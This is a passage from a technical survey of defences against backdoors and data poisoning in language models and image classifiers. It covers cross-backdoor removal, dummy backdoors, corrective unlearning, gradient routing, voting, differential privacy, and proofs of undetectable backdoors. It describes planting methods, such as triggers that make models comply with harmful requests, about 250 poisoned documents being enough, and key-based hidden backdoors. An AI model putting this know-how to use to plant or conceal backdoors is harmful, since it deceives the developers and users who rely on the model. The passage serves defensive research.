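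The French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B shows how uneven the results were. Before any removal, the French trigger worked almost every time. Training the model to ignore the German trigger suppressed the French backdoor, although the French trigger never appeared in that training. Removing either letter-case backdoor also suppressed it, but removing the "bob" backdoor left it almost unchanged.

It is not surprising that German affected French, but it is harder to explain why French and letter case each affected the other. Removing backdoors from other classes had little effect on the fixed sentences "bob" and "alice", which still worked nearly every time. Even removing one of these two did not reliably weaken the other. Yet removing them had some effect on other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism than a general behaviour does.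 If so, training that removes a fixed sentence would disturb parts of the model that other backdoors use, while training that removes the other backdoors would not disturb enough of the fixed sentence's mechanism to weaken it much.

Bouger's team planted all eight backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models in a single training run, unlike the situation a defender would face with an attacker's backdoor. The Gaperon models are closer to that situation, because their developers had deliberately put French and German backdoors into the original pretraining data and Bouger's team added the other six afterwards. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the later lower-case backdoor made the older French and German ones less effective. So removing one backdoor can weaken another from an earlier stage of training, at least for some pairs.

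### Measuring how alike two removals are

To explain which pairs affect each other, Bouger and colleagues compared what the removals did inside the model. Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), covers two kinds of component: attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and MLP blocks, which process the activations at each word separately.

Suppose that b is the French backdoor and b′ the German one. The calculation goes like this:

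1. Take English texts and add the French trigger to the end of each. Call this set D_b.
2. Run the original backdoored model and the model without the French backdoor on these texts. For each component ℓ, record how far its activation at the last word differs between the two models, and average over the texts. This gives one number per component, d_b(ℓ).
3. Do the same with the model from which the team removed the German backdoor, still using the French trigger. This gives d_b′(ℓ).
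4. Add up the differences over all components:

CASD(b′, b) = Σ_ℓ | d_b′(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ) |

A low value means that, on texts with the French trigger, removing German changed each component by about as much as removing French did. The measure compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could push the same component equally far in different directions and still have a distance of zero.

The team calculated the distance at each step of each removal and compared it with the remaining attack success. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise and fall together, was 0.929 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.721 for Gaperon-8B. For individual backdoors in Gaperon-8B, it ranged from 0.371 (negative sentiment) to 0.879 (German).

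As a removal proceeds, the distance shrinks, but the other backdoor seems to keep working as before until the distance falls below a threshold, when attack success drops sharply. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the removals that worked all ended below a distance of about 300. The "bob" backdoor survived because no removal from another class got close enough to its threshold. The threshold differs between backdoors and between models, and a defender who stops before reaching it may see no benefit.

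These correlations are high, but the way distance is measured may explain part of them. The activations at the end of the trigger determine what the model writes next. If removing German has stopped the model from switching to French, those activations must have changed, probably in the direction that removing French would have moved them. The distance therefore partly measures whether the backdoor has stopped working.

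A defender also cannot use this measure to check on an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires both the backdoor's trigger, to build D_b, and a model from which somebody has already removed the backdoor.

### Dummy backdoors

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested the procedure in the order a defender would follow, starting with models that already contained a backdoor. They call the backdoor that the defender plants a dummy. In their main experiments, every unknown backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The trigger was a long random string, a request rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, or a request with a particular sentence structure.

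The dummy's trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic". To plant it, the team fine-tuned the model on 200 harmful requests that contained the word, each paired with a harmful answer. They also included harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model did not learn to comply with harmful requests in general. To remove it, they fine-tuned on 200 requests that contained "BadMagic", now paired with refusals. The two stages took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

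The table shows the percentage of harmful requests containing the unknown trigger that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse after each defence. BEEAR, which is related to latent adversarial training, perturbs a single middle layer.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusal training, no trigger | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
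| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR did well on the random string, but it also lowered the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. With the dummy method, the score stayed at about 5.4. The dummy method also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, and on models with three unknown backdoors at once.

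The refusal training column shows that teaching the model to refuse harmful requests is not enough on its own, and that something about the dummy adds to the effect. It doesn't show that planting the dummy is necessary. Testing that would require training a model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without planting the backdoor first. The numbers are also a little rough, because they come from single runs on 99 requests and refusals were identified by a keyword search.

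Removing one backdoor nearly removed the other, even though "BadMagic" has nothing in common with Shakespearean English, so the model probably did not just learn to disregard odd words. Iwahana and colleagues think that both backdoors use the same mechanism to switch the model from refusal to compliance. They measured the average change that each trigger causes in the activations and compared the directions of these changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was usually between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same form, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different forms.

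Two backdoors that both produce harmful answers might have similar activations only because the answers are similar. The team checked this with a jailbreak that needs no backdoor, a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. On 16 requests where all three methods led to closely matching answers, the two backdoors' activations still resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak's. This suggests that similar answers are not the whole explanation, though 16 requests is a small sample.

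The team then tried a dummy backdoor that had the same form of trigger as the unknown one, a single odd string, but a different behaviour. The dummy made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", and the team removed it in the hope of weakening an unknown backdoor for harmful requests. The unknown backdoor's success rate went from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama, from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen, and from 82.8% to 83.8% on Mistral.

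A real defender would not be able to detect this failure, because the dummy is the only backdoor the defender can test. The dummy had fallen to 2% or less in all three models, as it does when the method works.

### Purification without a clean reference

A defender can also use planted backdoors to find the parts of the model that backdoors in general depend on, and then reset those parts. Li and Kim (2026) do this in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. Many earlier defences compare the suspect model with a clean version of it, which a defender rarely has. Li and Kim make both models for the comparison from the suspect model.

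1. They fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on 500 clean examples, and another copy on the same examples plus poisoned versions with an invented trigger and behaviour.
2. They subtract the first copy's weights from the second's. Both copies inherit whatever backdoor the suspect model already had, so it largely cancels out, and what remains is the effect of the new poison.
3. They repeat this with six different combinations of trigger, behaviour and clean data.
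4. They score every channel in the MLP blocks, a channel being a small group of weights that work together.
5. They reset the channels with the highest scores to random values and repair the model by fine-tuning it on about 200 clean examples.

If Δᵢⱼ is the change that the poison of variant i makes to channel j, and N is the number of variants, the score is

sⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ · (average over pairs i, l of max{0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₗⱼ)})

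The first term is large when poison changes the channel a lot, and the second is large when different poisons change it in the same direction. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01.

They concentrate on MLP blocks because, in an experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, undoing the changes that poisoning had made to those blocks removed the backdoor, while undoing the changes to the attention heads did not. They had to clear at least 12 consecutive MLP blocks to disable the backdoor, so the model stores the link between trigger and behaviour redundantly, and a defender cannot remove it by changing a single block.

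Resetting 3% of the channels in Llama-2-7B-Chat lowered the average attack success rate from 28.2% to 2.1% for backdoors that made the model insult the user, and from 82.0% to 6.7% for backdoors that made it refuse harmless requests. Each average covers five ways of planting a backdoor. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the refusal backdoors still worked 26.5% of the time even after the team reset 8% of the channels. Kim and colleagues compared this method, under the name BD-VAX, with NEEDLE and found that it did less well.

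The evidence that backdoors have a common signature is mixed. In a version of the method that alters only a small add-on to the weights, using six variants instead of one cut attack success on refusal backdoors from 40.9% to 10.7%, so comparing several variants clearly helps. But when Li and Kim scored channels by the size of the change alone, attack success was similar, at 10.3%. Agreement between the variants, the part of the formula meant to detect a shared signature, mainly protected the model's general ability.

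"Without prior knowledge" is also an overstatement. The defender doesn't need the trigger or a clean model, but still has to guess what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do. When Li and Kim took the channels they had found by planting insult backdoors and reset them in a model with a refusal backdoor, attack success fell only from about 99% to 84%. It fell to 7.5% when the planted backdoors also caused refusals.

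### Guessing the kind of fault

Iwahana's and Li's experiments both indicate that the planted backdoor's behaviour has to match the unknown one's, and that the form of the trigger matters much less. In *Backdoor Collapse*, however, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) say that the planted backdoors need not resemble the unknown one. They plant two that make the model give a neutral answer, "What can I say", then train it to answer normally when either trigger is present. Across three models, this left an average attack success rate of 4.41%. On Llama-3-8B, the rate was 2.9%, compared with 90.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data.

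They attribute this to the new backdoors overwriting the old one. After the planting, the attacker's trigger also tends to produce "What can I say", so the later training corrects the model's responses to all the triggers together. To encourage this, they add a loss term that pulls the final-layer activations for the two planted triggers towards each other.

It is unclear how far this solves the problem. In the case that Lin and colleagues examine most closely, the model classifies the sentiment of short texts, and the unknown backdoor adds "Aha" to the start of its answer. The known and unknown backdoors therefore both insert a short stock phrase into answers to the same narrow kind of question, which makes them more alike than an insult and a recipe for a weapon. The method may be broader than this case suggests, because the team also reports low attack success for backdoors that attackers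 introduced through preference training or by editing weights. If the method works by overwriting, the defender has to plant the known backdoor after the attacker plants the unknown one. Bouger's team planted most of its backdoors simultaneously, which would have left little to overwrite and might explain why "bob" and "alice" survived so well in its models.

It is also hard to predict which behaviours are similar enough for removing one to affect the other. Few people would have guessed that switching to French and writing in capitals are, while two fixed sentences are not. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant one dummy for each kind of backdoor they can think of, but warn that this would take more computing and might harm the model. It would also leave out any kind the defender didn't think of. In terms of the four levels of knowledge, these methods work for a defender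 who knows what kind of backdoor to expect, and become unreliable for one who knows only that there may be a backdoor.

Both Bouger's and Iwahana's teams point out that an attacker who knows about the method could design a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual way, unlike anything a defender is likely to plant and remove, but neither team tested this. *Plato's Form* (2026) did include attackers who adapt to the defence. Its method builds a prototype of a backdoor from a collection of clean and backdoored models, then suppresses whatever in the suspect model aligns with the prototype. It balanced removing the backdoor with keeping the model useful better than six other defences did, including against backdoors with no explicit trigger. However, the defender still has to assemble a collection that resembles the attack.

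### A fair test on unlike triggers

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their eight triggers all had the same form, and that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of three rare words. They checked this with only one pair of backdoors, which is too few to settle the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis and kept the French trigger as it was. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the first result to the choice of pair, since other backdoors, such as the letter-case ones, had shown stronger links with French.

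A better test would vary triggers and behaviours independently, combining each behaviour with several forms of trigger, such as rare words, emojis, a writing style, a date or perhaps a topic of conversation. Researchers could then compare pairs of backdoors that share only a trigger form, only a behaviour, or neither. Pairs that share neither matter most to a defender who knows nothing about the backdoor, and apart from the owl case, these experiments hardly test them.

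The test would also need a stricter control, because clean text rules out ordinary forgetting but contains no odd words for the model to learn to ignore. A second control could train on texts that contain three rare words which never served as a trigger, followed by the normal continuation. If the backdoors faded there too, planting a known backdoor would be unnecessary. The learning rate should be the same throughout, because Bouger and colleagues found that a higher one increases transfer. Li and Kim report that CROW's published results used an unusually high learning rate, at which plain fine-tuning on the same data also reduced attack success substantially.

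To measure the method's effect on a model's general ability, researchers would also have to apply it to a model with no backdoor. In Bouger's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 60.3 to 54.0 after the planting stage and barely changed during the removals. The team attributes the loss to the extra pretraining, which is plausible, but every model in the comparison, including the control, had received the backdoors. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran eight backdoor defences for image classifiers on practically unpoisoned copies of the models. Seven lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the model. Most owners of a suspect model probably have a clean one, so they would accept this damage without any benefit.

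Two separate teams should run the experiment, as in the replication of the sleeper agents. One would plant the unknown backdoor, and the other would then choose the dummy backdoor, the learning rate and the stopping point without access to the first team's trigger. Li and Kim found that the best share of channels to reset varies between models and tasks, so the second team would have to guess that share too.

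Finally, the first team would have to try to restore its backdoor with a little more training. Bouger, Iwahana and Li all measured attack success soon after the removal, so the unknown backdoors may be either gone or dormant. None of these methods comes with a proof of removal, though such proofs exist for some special kinds of backdoor.

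## Bad training data of which only part has been found

Instead of working on the model, a developer can search the training data for a planted fault. The search may find some of the attacker's documents but will probably miss others, because a large model's training data contains billions of words and an attacker needs very few documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how few poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words), and was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

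The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data for a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and for one planted in fine-tuning that made a chat model comply with harmful requests.

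Removing only some of the planted documents may not be enough. If an attacker plants 500 and the developer finds half, the other 250 are enough to create the backdoor again when the developer retrains. Finding 80% would leave 100, which was too few in these experiments. But a developer who doesn't know how many documents the attacker planted can't tell what share they have found.

### Why retraining can fail

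Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, turned this situation into a formal problem. Let D be the training data, M the manipulated part of it, and F the part of M that the developer has found. The share found is

α = |F| / |M|

A corrective unlearning method takes D, F and the trained model. It must correct the model's answers on every input the manipulation affects, including inputs that resemble nothing in F, without making other answers worse.

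Retraining on everything except F counts as exact unlearning, because F has no influence on the new model. But the data for the retraining is

D \ F = (D \ M) ∪ (M \ F)

and the last term is the bad data that nobody found. The retrained model can learn the fault again from that.

Goel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They planted a backdoor by adding a small white patch to 500 training images, 1% of the total, and giving them all the same label. Retraining without the images the developer had found did not help until those made up at least 80% of the bad images. When the team instead swapped the labels on half of the cats and dogs, retraining helped steadily more as the developer found more of the mislabelled images.

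A developer can try to use the known bad examples to find the rest. This is easy if all the bad examples contain the same strange phrase, but Goel and colleagues point out that it may be impossible when the developer has only a few examples and the manipulation is subtle. *Delta-Influence* (2024) searches for the rest by estimating which training examples contributed most to the bad behaviour. According to the paper, earlier tracing methods found only a few poisoned examples and flagged many clean ones, so deleting the flagged data did not remove the poison's effect and made the model much less accurate.

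One existing method in Goel's comparison, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did work on the backdoor with a small sample. It measures how strongly each weight affects the loss on F, compared with its effect on the rest of the data, and shrinks the weights for which this ratio is unusually high. With only 10% of the poisoned images, it restored correct answers on pictures with the patch. It did not fix the label swap between cats and dogs, probably because the swap was spread over many weights, none with a ratio above 200, while the backdoor depended on a few weights, some with ratios around 800. In the poisoning tests on CIFAR-10, the method also lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 8.9 percentage points.

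In all these tests, F was a random sample of M. A developer who checks a random sample of the training data would have such a set, but one who searches for suspicious text would mostly find the clumsiest examples, and may learn little about the others from them.

### RELOAD and the stored gradient

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RELOAD, a method from privacy research. Most unlearning methods need the forget set, which is the data to be unlearned, so a company that receives a deletion request has to keep that data until unlearning is finished. RELOAD uses a stored gradient instead, so the company can delete the data at once. A gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased.

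The trick is simple. The loss on a dataset is a sum over its examples, so the gradient is a sum too. If R is the data that remains after deleting F, then

∇L(F) = ∇L(D) − ∇L(R)

and the developer can calculate the gradient on F without having F. The method has five steps:

1. At the end of training, store ∇L(D), the gradient on all the data.
2. After deleting F, calculate ∇L(R) on what remains and subtract it from the stored gradient.
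3. Change the weights by one step in the direction that increases the loss on F.
4. Give each weight a "knowledge value", and reset the weights with the lowest values.
5. Fine-tune the model on R.

Step 3 happens only once because the stored gradient describes the model as it was at the end of training, and goes out of date as soon as the weights change. For weight k, the knowledge value in step 4 is

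KV_k = (|∇_k L(D) − ∇_k L(R)| + c) / (|∇_k L(D)| + c)

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A low value means that the deleted examples hardly push on the weight. Newatia and colleagues take this as a sign that the weight already fits those examples well and so holds knowledge of them. It could equally mean that the weight has nothing to do with them, so the reasoning behind this step is less convincing than its results.

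Those results include Goel's poisoning test. When the developer had found only 10 of the 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, RELOAD restored high accuracy on the affected images. Most rival methods did poorly when only a small share had been found. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one rival did better than RELOAD but took more than twice as long.

This success is surprising because step 5 trains on the 90 poisoned images that nobody found. Perhaps the fine-tuning's learning rate is too low to restore the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it was less than a sixth of the rate in the original training. If so, a developer who later trained the model on the same data at a higher learning rate might bring the backdoor back.

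RELOAD also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In the poisoning tests, it reset about 40% of the weights on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, it reset 24% of the weights, and accuracy fell by about 13 points. The losses were smaller, about 3 and 5 points, in a separate comparison of RELOAD's variants. Retraining without the known bad images slightly raised ordinary accuracy but left the backdoor in place.

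"Forget set-free" means that the developer doesn't have to store the examples to be forgotten. Somebody must still decide which examples to leave out of R, because otherwise the subtraction gives zero. The version for language models doesn't use the stored gradient. It needs prompts about the subject to forget, such as "Who is Harry Potter?", so the developer must be able to name that subject.

### Giving a topic its own weights

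The methods so far try to clean a model after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prepare for the removal during training. The developer reserves part of the network for an unwanted topic, lets examples of that topic change mainly that part, and deletes that part after training.

If the developer can label the unwanted examples, it may seem simpler to filter them out of the data. The argument for routing is that labels are never complete. An unwanted example without a label passes through a filter, and the model learns from it as usual. With routing, Cloud and colleagues suggest, a process they call absorption takes place:

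1. The labelled examples create useful features in the reserved weights.
2. These features also help the model predict unlabelled examples of the same topic, because the whole network takes part in each prediction.
3. The model now makes smaller errors on those examples, so there is less reason for training to build the same features elsewhere.

They tested this with a small model trained on children's stories. The unwanted topic was any story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland. When some of those stories had no label, routing removed more of the topic than filtering did, even after the team retrained the model on 64 forest stories. For comparison, they trained a model with one module for labelled forest stories and another for everything else, with only one active at a time. Deleting the forest module removed the topic only when every forest story had a label. This supports the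 explanation, because features in an inactive module can't help with an unlabelled story.

Absorption can also spread from a few words to a subject. In a model with 700 million parameters, the team routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After the team deleted the reserved part and briefly retrained the model, its loss had risen by 0.182 on biology texts and by 0.032 on general text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation only lowered the increase on biology texts to 0.171, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in those texts.

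Routing did make the models worse at other things, and more so when the team applied it to more data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage with a variant called selective gradient masking. It treats each training example according to its label:

| Label | How the model makes its prediction | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted topic | With all its weights | Only the reserved weights |
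| Harmless | With the reserved weights set to zero | Only the other weights |
| None | With all its weights | All weights |

The second row trains the rest of the network to manage without the reserved part, so that deleting it does less harm.

Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They measured how much Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights by estimating how much Spanish text a normal model would need to reach the same level. In one run, the 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and larger models leaked less. Filtering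 has 100% leakage by definition, because the model trains normally on any Spanish the filter misses.

For a more realistic test, with label errors that were accidental, the team trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from an automatic classifier. An article classed as medicine or chemistry may still teach some biology. The team compared masking with two filters. One removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Relearning biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning after masking, the same as after the stricter filter, but only 50 after a standard unlearning method. Masking needed about 5 or 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

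These models are small, but results from a newer method suggest that the approach works at larger sizes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) trained models with up to 5 billion parameters, giving each of several topics a separate module. With correct labels, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its topic. In a test where half of the data had no labels, deleting a module removed more than filtering did.

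The evidence that routing works despite missing labels is therefore fairly good, but it is weaker when labels are not missing at random. In the stories, the Spanish text and Roland's test, the unlabelled examples were chosen at random, so the labelled ones were a representative sample of the topic. A real classifier misses the examples that look least like the others, and an attacker would try to write such examples. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question.

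Routing also requires the developer to choose a topic, such as virology, and reserve weights for it before training starts. A developer who has found some of an attacker's documents could retrain the model, routing those documents to reserved weights, and hope that what it learns from the missed ones ends up in the same weights. That would be worth trying, but these experiments removed only topics and languages, so they don't show whether routing can remove triggers.

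### Voting among models trained on separate data

Some guarantees don't require developers to have examples of the bad data or know its topic, as long as the number of bad training examples stays below a limit. SISA, a training scheme designed to reduce the retraining needed to delete data, provides one such guarantee. It trains separate models on different parts of the data and has them vote on each answer, so a few bad examples can't change the result when the vote is clear.

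Suppose that 100 models vote on a question, and 70 choose answer A while 30 choose answer B. Suppose also that 19 of the training examples are poisoned. Each example belongs to one shard, so the poison has reached at most 19 models. Without it, at worst, all 19 of those models would have voted for B instead of A. The result would have been 51 to 49, and A would still have won. With 20 poisoned examples it could have been a tie. In general, if n_A models vote for the winner and n_B for the runner-up, no set of k examples can have decided the result as long as

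n_A − n_B > 2k

The developer doesn't have to find the 19 examples or know what the attacker wanted. The models give the same answer to this question as they would have if all 19 had been deleted, though it may still be wrong for other reasons. The argument requires that each example's shard depend only on that example, so that deleting one doesn't move the others, and that the random choices in training be fixed in advance.

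Keeping the guarantee at the scale of a real attack would greatly reduce capability. To survive 250 poisoned documents, a vote needs a margin of more than 500, which means at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of Souly's largest models into 501 shards would leave about 520 million tokens each. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio each shard is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Hundreds of such models voting together would still be far less capable than one large model. For longer answers, they would have to vote on every token and reach a large enough margin each time.

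The bound is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that a single document can take over a model, and in Souly's experiments 100 documents could not. But those experiments give developers only an estimate, not a guarantee.

### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy provides a similar guarantee with a single model by limiting how much any one example can affect the result of training. The usual method caps each example's contribution to every weight update, then adds random noise to the update.

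Let A be the training method, whose result depends partly on chance, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. The method is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S)

S can be any set, including "all models that have this backdoor", so the bound holds for backdoors that nobody has thought of. A smaller ε makes the bound stricter.

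The bound for a group follows by changing one example at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so for datasets that differ in k examples

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kε) · P(A(D′) ∈ S)

Take ε = 0.1, and suppose that training on clean data would produce a certain backdoor by accident once in a million runs. With 10 poisoned examples, the probability is at most e times as high, or 2.7 in a million. With 250 examples, the factor is e^25, about 72 billion, and the bound allows any probability up to 1. To get the factor for 250 examples back down to 2.7, the developer would need ε = 0.004, which takes much more noise. (Practical versions usually add a small extra term to the right-hand side, and that term grows with the group as well.)

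Noise makes the model less accurate, which Goel and colleagues mention as a general drawback of privacy guarantees. The cap also does harm, because it limits the influence of useful documents as well as poisoned ones. If only three documents in the training data describe a rare disease, a strict limit on the influence of any three documents prevents the model from learning much about it. Voting has the same problem, because the other models would outvote the few that were trained on those documents.

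Neither guarantee helps against a capability that the model learned from a large share of its data. In Shilov's Wikipedia experiment, biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. If a developer split that text at random among 100 models, every model would learn some biology, and they would often agree on the answer. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models rules out the influence of at most 49 examples. With differential privacy, the factor e^(kε) would be so large for thousands of articles that the bound would be useless unless ε were tiny. Better mathematics would not solve this, because training that gave nearly the same model with or without any 3.7% of the data would keep out biology and every harmless subject of that size.

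## Undetectable backdoors and the proofs that some can still be removed

Voting and differential privacy protect developers who run the training themselves. A company that buys or downloads a finished model can only test it and, if it has the weights, inspect them. Cryptographers have proved that for some models neither testing nor inspection will reveal a backdoor. They have also proved that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding out whether it was there.

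### What no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's accuracy tests. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell these approvals to applicants.

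They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one that honest training would have produced. If h is the honest classifier, h̃ the backdoored one and T any efficient test that answers yes or no, then the difference

| P(T(h̃) = yes) − P(T(h) = yes) |

must be negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. The definition covers tests that nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment can only show that a backdoor got past the tests that researchers tried.

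What Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues can prove depends on the defender's access to the classifier. If the defender can only send it inputs and read its answers, the result covers every kind of classifier and every training procedure. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These are enough to create digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ would be as hard as forging a signature. Even after catching several doctored applications, a bank couldn't produce new ones, so it couldn't build a set of triggered inputs to train against.

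The result for defenders who hold the weights is much narrower. It covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, and each proof has its own assumption:

- Random Fourier features is a method that fills the hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a grid with many dimensions.
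- The other kind is a network of simple on-off units (ReLUs) with random hidden weights. Here the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. In sparse PCA, one has to decide whether random-looking data vary slightly too much along some hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

In both cases the defender may have every weight and all the training data and still be unable to tell whether the model has a backdoor. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. So even a proof that the company trained the model correctly would not be enough, unless the bank supplied the random numbers or could check them. These backdoors are weaker than the signature-based ones in that anyone who has seen a single triggered input can trigger the backdoor on others.

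A buyer who trains a model further on clean data may not disturb a hidden backdoor at all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that any neural network has an equivalent of similar size that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes it. A buyer would probably notice that fine-tuning did nothing, so this is a poor way to hide a backdoor, but the result rules out any general proof that fine-tuning removes backdoors. They leave open whether the backdoors that stay hidden from someone reading the weights can also survive fine-tuning.

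### An extension to standard image classifiers

Those one-layer networks are much simpler than modern models. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (May 2026) proved a similar result for pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They assume that sparse PCA is hard and allow the defender to read every weight.

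Unlike a layer of random numbers, the weights of a trained network have no known distribution, so the proof defines a clean model as the original classifier with a little random noise added to some of its weights. If the original classifies images by a wide enough margin, the noise changes none of its answers, so a sound detector should accept the noisy copy too. The theorem is that, as the layers grow wider, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the backdoored model from this noisy copy.

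The theorem leaves a buyer one option. If the noise itself is noticeable, the buyer could reject every model that seems to contain it, but this would mean rejecting harmless models too. The theorem also describes what happens as networks grow, so it is less informative about any particular network of fixed size.

The experiments suggest that the attack works at realistic sizes anyway. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger losses. Across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which means they were right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some combinations, but not reliably.

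Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more work into neutralising backdoors without identifying them. They also mention an earlier construction that covers language models, but it depends on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical.

### Correcting errors without looking for them

It is possible to remove something without being able to detect it. Handwashing, for example, removes germs that nobody can see, and does no harm if there are none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, crediting it to the cryptographer Or Zamir. They look for a similar way to remove undetectable backdoors from models, using a technique from the 1980s called program self-correction.

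Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, so that results wrap round after n − 1 like the hours on a clock. The program gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which. To add x and y, the user never relies on asking for x + y directly:

1. Pick a random number u between 0 and n − 1.
2. Ask the program for x + u and for y − u.
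3. Ask it to add those two answers.
4. Repeat with fresh values of u and take the majority answer.

If P is the program, one round computes

C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

and the two u's cancel. Take n = 100, x = 37 and y = 85. If u is 60, the program should answer 97 and 25, and then 22. That is correct, because 37 + 85 = 122, which wraps round to 22. The program might be wrong every time someone asks for 37 + 85, but the procedure hardly ever asks that.

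A round needs three correct answers, so it succeeds about 61% of the time (0.85³). When n is large, the majority answer from 101 rounds is wrong less than 1% of the time, and more rounds reduce this risk exponentially, without the user ever searching for the program's errors.

The example depends on the errors being scattered at random. An attacker could instead make the program wrong on every sum that starts with 37. With n = 100 this would spoil only 1% of additions, but every round for 37 + 85 asks for 37 + u, so every round would go wrong. To resist an attacker, each question has to look like a random draw from all possible inputs. The defender will then rarely ask about a corrupted input if the attacker has corrupted only a small share of them. Problems are called random self-reducible if the answer to a chosen question can be computed in this way from the answers to random ones.

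### What counts as a clean model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor very broadly, as whatever results when an attacker chooses among the many models that can reach a given accuracy. They aim to make that choice irrelevant.

Let D be the true distribution of inputs and correct labels. For each D, the defender settles on a "canonical" distribution G_ideal of clean models, for instance the models that honest training might produce. A mitigator is a procedure that takes the suspect model f, and perhaps some labelled samples, and returns a new model. It is secure if, for every f whose error is at most ε₀, the distribution G of its results satisfies

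TV(G, G_ideal) ≤ negl(s)

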